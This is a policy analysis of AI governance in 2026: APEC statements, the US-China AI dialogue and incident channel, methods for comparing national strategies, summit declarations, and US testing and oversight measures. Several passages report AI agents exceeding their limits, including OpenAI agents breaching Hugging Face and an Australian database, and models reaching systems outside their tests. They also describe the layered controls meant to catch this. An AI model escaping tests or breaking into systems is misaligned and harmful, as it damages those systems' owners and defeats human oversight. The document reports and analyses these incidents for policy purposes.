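APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026, a week after 29 countries signed the agreement on China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Their *Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (APEC, 2026) mentions the risks of "data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI".

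The previous year's ministerial statement referred to risks "related to safety, trust, reliability and accessibility" (APEC, 2025). That wording can cover a system that fails by itself, whereas the Chengdu examples mostly concern people who use technology to do harm. The Chengdu statement still calls for a safe and reliable digital environment, but it gives less attention to the failures that worry people who fear a loss of control.

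In Chengdu, ministers listed technical standards among several subjects on which members may voluntarily share good practice. They did not say which standards they meant or which body should write them.

Both governments could find something they wanted in the statement. The ministers encouraged support for open-source AI, which suits China because it has many of the leading open-weight models. They limited this to projects with "strong security assurance" and said members should respect intellectual property. They also said members should share technology only on "mutually acceptable terms", which protects American companies from demands to hand it over.

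The next day, an APEC forum on AI adopted a shorter text, the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). It covers secure development, responsible adoption, innovation and broad cooperation. Members promised to work on making cross-border data transfers easier, a long-standing American request. The statement only encourages them to "consider" policies on risk. Its most practical commitment is to hold policy discussions on AI at meetings of APEC's Digital Economy Steering Group.

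CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* argues that the ministers' agenda, though voluntary, gives the region a common reference point. That is reasonable for skills and internet access, where the statement is fairly detailed. But the statement is too vague on risk to help a government decide, for example, which tests a model should pass.

### What the leaders adopted in Shenzhen

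Before the leaders' summit in November, China sought agreement on a declaration with practical results on AI and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026) reports that the leaders adopted a text called the Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November. The weaker title may not matter much, because APEC's website lists the document as the leaders' declaration (APEC, 2026).

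The Outlook contains little about AI. In the Chinese text, reproduced by the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻 (*2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望*, 2026), the leaders praise the 2025 Initiative and repeat the Chengdu warning about deliberate misuse. Otherwise, AI appears only in the title of a ministers' meeting.

The leaders also adopted a statement on technology and jobs (APEC, 2026), which members will carry out mainly through a working group on human resources. In the body of the statement, they used the phrase "digital and emerging technologies" 14 times and named AI only when they mentioned the Initiative. In 2025, the leaders wrote about varying levels of "digital and AI literacy", but the corresponding passage in the new statement refers to "digital and emerging technologies literacy".

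This looks like a deliberate substitution. One plausible reason is that a neutral phrase spared the leaders an argument over vocabulary, since the US government had started saying "Super Intelligence" (SI) while China still said AI. Another possibility is that some members did not want new commitments on AI under any name.

The United States joined both APEC texts. They are in the name of all the leaders, neither records a dissent, and APEC could not have adopted them over an American objection. But neither contains a commitment to test AI models or report incidents. Separately, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety.

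### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The two governments' AI talks grew out of their trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the latest round of trade talks had included the first dialogue on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

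After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published almost identical accounts of what they had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
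| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government did not use the term. The omission matters little in practice, but it shows how differently the two governments can describe the same meeting.

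Both accounts are very short, and neither government published rules for the AI channel. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes China's statement on the whole summit as one page long and light on details. It also reports a separate plan for an agreement on military crisis communications between the two countries.

Linking AI to trade helps because Bessent and He meet often and can both reach their presidents. But it also means a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt talks about AI safety.

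### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not promise to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

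Bessent described a more specific result in a television interview on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). At the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover many more decisions.

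It is also much vaguer. Bessent did not define "major" or explain what the human has to do. An officer could approve an air campaign and then let AI choose thousands of targets without further review. Either government would struggle to prove that the other had broken such a promise.

It is unclear whether the two governments held the separate AI dialogue they had promised for November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so they may count the leaders' conversation there as fulfilling that promise. But there is no published list of tests they have compared or experts they have brought together.

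The two governments kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### What counts as an incident, and who answers?

The channel is for "serious incidents", but neither government has published a definition. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, they showed why the two governments need one. The US government could treat such a breach as a matter for the company and the police, or it could warn China because similar agents might attack Chinese systems.

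Deliberate attacks are even harder to handle. If Chinese hackers used an AI model to attack an American hospital, the United States might want to report the incident, but China might see the report as an accusation and deny involvement. The channel would work better for accidents, but when an attack begins, nobody may know whether a person is directing the AI.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also do not specify how soon a government must send a warning, or whether a company must tell its own government first. If companies have no such duty, officials may learn about an incident too late to warn anyone.

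A working phone line between the two governments can still fail if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The same could happen if an AI incident came at an equally tense moment.

### Do thin agreements lead to stronger ones?

The APEC texts and the bilateral agreements are all voluntary and leave each government in charge of its own companies. In Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly guard against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", a risk close to the one APEC members named in Chengdu. Only the bilateral talks deal directly with incidents and the testing of advanced models.

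Supporters see such agreements as a start. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials could make stability last longer than personal diplomacy alone would.

There are good precedents in both US-Soviet relations and APEC. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971, they committed to notifying each other immediately of accidental or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. In November 1996, APEC leaders backed an agreement to remove tariffs on computers and other technology. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) concluded it a month later, and its tariff cuts were binding.

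The opposing view is that weak agreements replace stronger ones, because they let governments claim progress without accepting any limits. Some earlier efforts did achieve little. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never held a second round. APEC members agreed in 2012 to cut tariffs on 54 environmental goods, but WTO talks on a broader, binding agreement collapsed in 2016.

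The 1996 agreement succeeded because negotiators had a list of products and an organisation that could make tariff cuts binding. APEC's AI texts contain nothing as specific, and the United States would not accept a global body with authority over AI. The Initiative may improve training and investment by 2030, but it is unlikely to turn into safety rules. APEC ministers used narrower language on risk in their 2026 statement than in their 2025 statement.

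The incident channel has a better chance because both governments would benefit from early warnings, and neither would have to slow its companies down to provide them. Washington and Beijing could start with a short list of incidents, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control and breaking into foreign systems, and extend it later.

There is little evidence that these agreements have displaced anything stronger between the two powers. Neither had backed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which came before the Washington summit. Other countries have more reason to worry, because the US government could point to its talks with China when Britain asks for common standards at the G20. Australia also would not have learned about the OpenAI agent in its database through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

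Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could agree there on which offices will run the channel and have them test it regularly, as Washington and Moscow did every hour with their hotline.

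## Does the text of a strategy predict what a government does?

Within ten days in February 2026, the US government voted against the appointments to the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a summit in New Delhi that it totally rejected global governance of AI, and then endorsed that summit's declaration in favour of more international cooperation. Someone who had read only the speech would not have expected the endorsement. America's AI Action Plan is a better guide to this behaviour, because in it the White House tells officials to work within international bodies to resist regulation.

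Other strategies are worse predictors of what governments do. Canada's 2026 strategy does not mention the AI treaty that its government had signed a year earlier. Britain published its plan before Andy Burnham became prime minister and began to seek global standards.

### How researchers compare strategies

The first step is to choose the documents. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies because they were not in English, but language need not be a barrier. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) built a glossary of AI terms in English and Arabic for their study of the Gulf states, *AI Governance in the GCC States*.

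The next step is coding, which means labelling passages by topic. Faveri and Bhasin read the strategies once to list recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread each one and copied the passages that matched a label into a spreadsheet. Spain's promise of training grants, for example, went under "Increase High-Skilled AI Workers and Graduate Students". Finally, they replaced each entry with a 1 if the label applied and a 0 if not, and added up the results. Support for national AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 strategies, and respect for human dignity in fewer than 35.

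Two people can read the same passage differently, so careful researchers have a second person code the documents independently. A good example comes from a neighbouring field. For *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), two researchers coded 36 documents that American states had written for schools, and agreed on 86.3% of their answers. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who guess will often both say yes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

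kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reported kappa for the 28 yes-or-no questions is 0.73, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. If both figures cover the same answers, chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, and the two coders achieved 73% of the possible improvement over chance.

After settling their differences, the two researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, check all 1,080 answers. It flagged 145, and they accepted its correction in 60 cases, which means they later judged about one in 18 of their agreed answers to be wrong.

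Faveri and Bhasin do not describe a second coder. At an error rate of one in 18, about four of their 74 strategies would be miscoded on any one label. That could explain the difference between the 61 governments that want to build capacity and the 59 that want to lead in AI, but not the much larger one between the 68 strategies that mention ethical AI and the 23 that make human rights a goal.

Albous and colleagues counted words by machine using TF-IDF, a common measure that multiplies how often a word appears in one document by a weight that falls as more documents use it. In the standard formula, a word that appears in every document gets a weight of zero. The method is good at finding what makes one country's strategy unusual, but it can miss a subject that every government considers important.

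Topic modelling software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. An early study used it to group 12 national strategies, according to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025). *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) applied the technique to 13 texts from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN, and also coded six of them by hand. Experts decide what each group of words is about, so the results still depend on human judgment.

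The closest and slowest method is to read each text section by section, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) does for binding and official texts, in the original language and in English. The paper records a risk only if a specific passage addresses it. This method is better for comparing obligations, but it works best on laws, which are more exact than strategies.

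### What the counts cannot show

A spreadsheet that marks each topic a strategy mentions with a 1 doesn't distinguish a chapter from a single sentence. Brazil's plan would get a 1 for regulation and governance, which receive less than 0.5% of its budget. Some mentions may not be commitments, because Albous and colleagues counted terms wherever they appeared, including in titles and background passages.

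Totals by year can mislead as well. Faveri and Bhasin's sample has 18 strategies from 2019 and nine from 2020, so the count for a theme that appeared in every strategy would fall by half even though the theme was just as common. Faveri and Bhasin warn readers about this, and add that percentages would be unreliable with so few documents.

Governments that use similar wording do not always have similar intentions. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies closely match the African Union's, and suggest that governments with little expertise of their own use the regional text as a template. This can't fully explain the match, because Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, six years before the African Union adopted one. But where a government did borrow its text, the wording reflects the template more than the government's plans.

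In the early 2020s, Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* treated national plans as signals from which outsiders could predict what governments would do. In *What Explains Governments Interest in Artificial Intelligence?*, Fatima, Desouza and colleagues sorted the contents of plans by how intentional and truthful they were. Brookings' *Winners and losers in the fulfillment of national artificial intelligence aspirations* then considered whether 44 countries could achieve what they had planned.

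These studies use signalling theory, the idea from economics that a statement is more believable if it would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. Paying for a UN office is therefore stronger evidence that a government supports the UN than praise in a strategy, which costs almost nothing.

### A test with five signs

Anyone can use this idea to check a strategy's international promises against five things that are open to public view:

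1. The bodies that the government names in its text, and what it promises to do there. This costs the least.
2. The declarations it signs. Breaking a voluntary declaration has no legal penalty, but critics can quote it.
3. Its recorded votes. These are hard to explain away, but they are rare, because the UN adopts many AI texts without a vote.
4. The rank of the people it sends. Presidents and ministers have little time, so their presence suggests that a subject matters to them.
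5. The money or staff it gives. This costs the most and is the hardest to fake.

A strategy predicted well if the government's later speeches, signatures and payments match the stance in its text. Only events after the strategy was written count, because it can't predict what has already happened. Combining this evidence into a score would be a mistake, because a missing signature can have an innocent explanation and one large payment can outweigh several speeches.

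### South Korea on the five signs

South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. In February 2026, the government approved its AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, with 99 tasks for ministries and 326 policy recommendations. According to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026), the government aims for first place only in physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, and wants to reach it by 2030. Digital Today's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three* describes the document as a statutory plan under the country's AI Basic Act, which gives it a firmer legal basis than most strategies.

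South Korea had already made its international aims public. *Korea's National AI Strategy*, a set of presentation slides (Kim, 2025), lists "Agenda-setting of K-AI norms at UN, APEC, etc." among the government's tasks. The norms centre on an "AI basic society", in which everyone benefits from AI in areas such as health care and education. On the first sign, South Korea names the UN and APEC and says it wants to set their agenda.

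South Korea also endorsed the declarations of all four AI summits and joined the American-led Pax Silica. It was not among the first supporters of the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. It has not signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty either, but this is weak evidence of its stance, because states that did not help negotiate the treaty, including South Korea, have to wait for an invitation. This record is consistent with a government that likes broad voluntary texts and wants to stay close to Washington.

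Votes add almost no evidence on whether a strategy's text predicts what a government does. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, only four countries voted against or abstained. South Korea was not one of them, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

The fourth sign is much stronger. President Yoon Suk-yeol opened the Seoul summit in May 2024, and his successor and political opponent, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the Security Council's AI debate in September 2025. In the United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the Secretary-General praises South Korea's leadership on responsible military AI. Lee's presence was partly luck, because the Council's presidency rotates every month and South Korea's turn included the week when world leaders come to New York. But his government chose the subject. A year later, Lee used his speech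 to the General Assembly to promote a "Global AI Hub", as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

South Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, will also co-chair the UN's next round of talks, the 2027 Global Dialogue, with the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The General Assembly's president appointed Cha in October 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

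The record on money and staff is mixed. At the Seoul summit, South Korea's President Yoon promised an AI safety institute, Asia Business Daily reported. The institute opened that November, and the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a basis in law, according to OECD (2026). The commitment continued under the next president. South Korea has also committed to funding and running APEC's Asia-Pacific AI Center.

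The hub, which would bring the AI work of several UN agencies together in South Korea, is the largest project and the least certain. ETNews' *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026) reports that six UN bodies signed letters of intent in Geneva in March 2026. In Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), South Korean officials say they beat six other countries, some of which had offered far more money, by presenting the agencies with a detailed plan. The officials have reason to credit their own ideas, but their account also means that South Korea secured the hub with what the newspaper calls a "relatively small contribution".

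In April 2026, South Korea's parliament approved 500 million won (about $370,000) to choose a site for a UN AI hub, ETNews reports. The science ministry plans to spend far more, 4.7 trillion won, on a South Korean AI model, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). But the 500 million won covers only the choice of a site, and officials were still discussing the hub's 2027 budget in May, so it is not yet known how much the government will spend on the hub.

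South Korea has made other promises of the same kind. In September 2026, it signed a letter of intent with the African Development Bank for a Korea-Africa AI hub, according to allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026). The letter is a firmer commitment than a speech, but a weaker one than funding the hub in a budget.

South Korea's text was a good guide to where the government would be active. The government was already preparing to host APEC when the slides appeared, so the text didn't predict that, but the hub and the Dialogue came later and are better evidence. The text was a poorer guide to how much the government would spend. It also doesn't explain why a country that wants to lead in AI should put so much effort into the UN. For South Korea, working through the UN is partly a way to reach the top three. Cha Jiho, a member of parliament who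 negotiated for the hub, said that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for South Korean AI companies.

South Korea alone cannot establish a general rule, and it is an easy case because its government likes to host international meetings. A government that stays quiet leaves far less evidence of its position.

### Who signed at the AI summits

The AI summits offer the best comparison between governments, because each ended with a text that they could accept or refuse.

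| Summit | Countries that endorsed its main declaration | US | UK | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 at first, plus the EU and the African Union | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

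The Seoul figure is for the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement the next day, also without China.

Published totals differ because countries can join late. For Paris, ThePrint reports 58 countries and the two unions, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories. For New Delhi, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations when the text came out. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries and two organisations.

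The United States, Britain and China each endorsed three of the four declarations, but their policies on international rules are very different. The number of endorsements is therefore a poor measure of commitment. The declaration each one refused is more informative.

China was absent in Seoul but, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, did not rule out taking part later, and it signed in Paris. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did take part in Seoul, as one of 16 developers that made voluntary safety commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

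### Why two governments refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text for almost opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. The US government published no separate explanation, but Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

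Britain's stated reason for not signing in Paris in 2025 is hard to reconcile with its decision to sign the New Delhi declaration a year later. The New Delhi declaration has no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah points out, and covers security in one short section on secure and trustworthy AI. If a lack of clarity had been the main obstacle in Paris, Britain should have refused again. A simpler explanation is that Britain did not want to sign without the United States in 2025 and did not have to in 2026. The British government never gave this reason, so it remains a guess, but it fits both decisions.

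The American change has more to do with wording. The Paris statement has "Inclusive and Sustainable" in its title. In the text, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, governments tie AI to human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Trump administration objects to much of this language, as Kratsios made clear at the New Delhi summit.

He had little to attack in the New Delhi declaration, which requires very little of anyone. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Governments promise to respect national sovereignty, and they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "human rights", "safety" and "risk" do not appear. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the text came out a day later than expected, with both American and Chinese support. India got the widest agreement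 of any summit in the series.

Paraguay, which had also voted against the UN panel, endorsed the New Delhi declaration too. The two decisions are compatible because a government can read a declaration before signing it and ignore it afterwards, but it cannot control the reports of a permanent panel.

### Support in words and support in money

Many governments back a body but give it little money. The UN's scientific panel won 117 votes but lists only three governments as donors. The others are not necessarily hypocrites, since all UN members pay into the regular budget, which covers part of the work, and many of the 117 are poor. But the 117 also include rich countries that could easily afford to donate.

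Participation in China's initiatives also drops when states have to commit more. About 100 states took part in the group of friends that China started at the UN for AI capacity-building, according to Natorski, but only 38 had signed the agreement on its World AI Cooperation Organization by November 2026. Joining the group commits a state to little more than attending meetings, while members of the new organisation will have to pay annual contributions and may displease the US government.

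A government can also do more than its speeches suggest. South Korean officials told Asia Business Daily that the United States was among the countries that competed for the Global AI Hub. If so, the US government was willing to host part of the UN's work on AI even though it rejects global governance of AI. The UN agencies want the hub to help them apply AI to problems such as health and food, which does not require authority over American companies.

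Most of these mismatches have ordinary causes. A new leader takes over, a text changes in the last week of negotiations, or a foreign ministry makes a promise that the finance ministry has not agreed to fund. Strategies predict government action best when they give officials a specific instruction, as the American plan does, or name a task and a forum, as South Korea's does. They are least reliable on spending, and their omissions are weak evidence of what a government will refuse.

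### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that Japan also wants to host one "at the earliest opportunity".

Governments are supposed to agree on common understandings about AI governance at the UN's Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. If a government opposes a rule in New York but accepts a similar one in Geneva, it would be objecting to the UN rather than to the rule itself.

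## What do the strategies themselves say about AI risk?

Most governments promise ethical or trustworthy AI in their strategies, but those words reveal little about what they would do with a dangerous model. Eight more specific items make it easier to compare them:

- Misuse for cyber or biological attack: someone uses AI to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon.
- Loss of control: AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily correct them.
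- Testing before release: the developer or an outsider checks a model for dangerous abilities before customers get it.
- Incident reporting: a developer tells an authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it.
- Conditions for stopping: a rule sets out what would halt a model's development or take it off the market.
- Liability: the law decides who pays when AI causes harm.
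- Emergency planning: a government prepares its response to a serious AI failure or attack.
- International verification: states can check whether other states keep their promises about AI.

### Six governments and eight items

In the table, "mentioned" means a government raises the subject without making anyone responsible for it. "Assigned" means an agency or institute is responsible for it, and "law" means a legal duty or power exists. The table counts only laws that expressly address AI, not general rules on hacking or negligence. It also leaves out US state laws, some of which go further than federal policy.

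| | United States | China | EU | UK | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | Action Plan (2025); Executive Order 14409 and company accord (2026) | National plan (2017); rules on generative AI (2023); "AI Plus" guidelines and safety framework (2025) | AI Act and product liability directive (2024) | AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025); the AI Security Institute's work; G20 plans (2026) | Hiroshima code (2023); AI law (2025) | Cyber reporting rules (2022); IndiaAI Mission (2024); AI governance guidelines (2025) |
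| Cyber or biological misuse | Assigned | Mentioned | Law | Assigned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Loss of control | Assigned (research only) | Mentioned | Law | Assigned (research only) | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Testing before release | Assigned (voluntary) | Law (public services) | Law | Assigned (voluntary) | Assigned (guidance only) | Assigned (voluntary) |
| Incident reporting | Assigned (voluntary) | Law (illegal content) | Law | Mentioned | Mentioned | Law (attacks on AI systems) |
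| Conditions for stopping | Absent | Law (services that break the rules) | Law | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Liability | Mentioned (as a burden to limit) | Mentioned | Law (from 9 December 2026) | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Emergency planning | Assigned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| International verification | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |

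Ten of the 48 entries are legal duties or powers, and six of them are the EU's. The United States has assigned five of the eight items to agencies but has made none of them a legal duty for AI developers. International verification is the rarest item. The EU has an entry for it only because the European Commission backed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which raises the idea.

### The US Action Plan

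The White House discusses several of these risks in some detail in its 2025 Action Plan. It admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It therefore wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems, and making them harder to trick.

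The stated reason is that the armed forces can't rely on a model when lives are at stake if nobody can predict what it will do. The White House does not discuss what should happen if a model resists its operators, so the table lists this as research only.

The strategy discusses evaluations in two chapters. In the chapter on innovation, it describes them as a way to measure how reliable AI is, and says regulators should explore using them when they apply existing law. In the chapter on security, it says the government should work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. Neither passage requires a company to hand over a model.

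The firmest wording is about biology. Researchers can order custom-made DNA from companies, and a malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous virus. The White House wants every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that check both the DNA sequence and the customer. It asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wants suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that a customer refused by one company would find it harder to buy from another. These duties would fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers, not AI developers, and a private laboratory without federal funding would be exempt.

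The plan gives three main instructions on AI incidents. The standards agency NIST is to help add AI to the standards and tools of emergency response teams. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is to revise its guides so that security officials consult AI specialists when something goes wrong. The Department of Homeland Security is to set up a centre where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI security, though all sharing is voluntary.

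Liability comes up only as something to limit. The White House tells officials to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden to see whether they rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The plan also recommends exploring features that reveal where an advanced chip is, to enforce American export controls and keep chips out of "countries of concern". Two governments that had agreed to limit AI development could use similar technology to verify each other's compliance, but the White House does not propose this.

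### The American testing centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center became CAISSI when the government changed its official term for AI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the centre. These include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples, though "such as" does not exclude it. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

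The centre first signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The government later renegotiated them to reflect the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to evaluations before release, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced.

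It is harder to say how well the centre is working. On 8 November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press story, said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the centre did stop publishing, the pause was partial or temporary, because NIST lists a draft guide under the centre's new name, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The guide is about how to measure "uplift", meaning how much AI helps a person do something, such as plan an attack.

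### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the official text, which sets up a voluntary procedure for the most capable models:

1. Officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it and therefore count as "covered frontier models".
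2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

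The classified test covers only cyber abilities. The order has no equivalent test for biological weapons or loss of control. It rules out mandatory licensing and does not let officials delay a release if a test goes badly.

Another part directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. That would cover a criminal who uses an agent to steal data, but it is less clear how it would apply to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

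Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Leading AI companies agreed to the framework at a meeting on 4 August, but the government had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

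Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and seems to exclude open-weight models. During a review, the government reportedly keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. It is also unclear how the framework fits with the testing centre's agreements. Tanner and colleagues point out that NIST, the centre's parent agency, has only a consultative role under the order.

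The government also has tools besides the voluntary procedure. In June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign staff. The company switched them off for everyone the same day, Fortune (2026) reported.

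The US government can therefore stop a deployment within hours. But neither the Action Plan nor the order sets out when the government would do so, so a developer can't check in advance whether its next model would be stopped. For this reason, the table lists conditions for stopping as absent.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text that asks companies to set up four layers of control for frontier models. If a model got onto the internet during a test that was supposed to be offline, the layers would work roughly like this:

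1. The company's monitoring should detect what the model has done. It covers both the model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developer intends.
2. An internal team checks whether the monitoring worked and whether the company has fixed the problem.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they found.

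The companies also agreed to make sure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways". This is the clearest recognition in the main US texts that a model can be dangerous without a malicious user. The commitment followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached systems outside their tests.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The four layers lead to a company's own board, so they are an internal system for catching problems. They do not count as incident reporting in the table's sense, because no outside authority receives the reports.

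### China's safety framework and the limits of its laws

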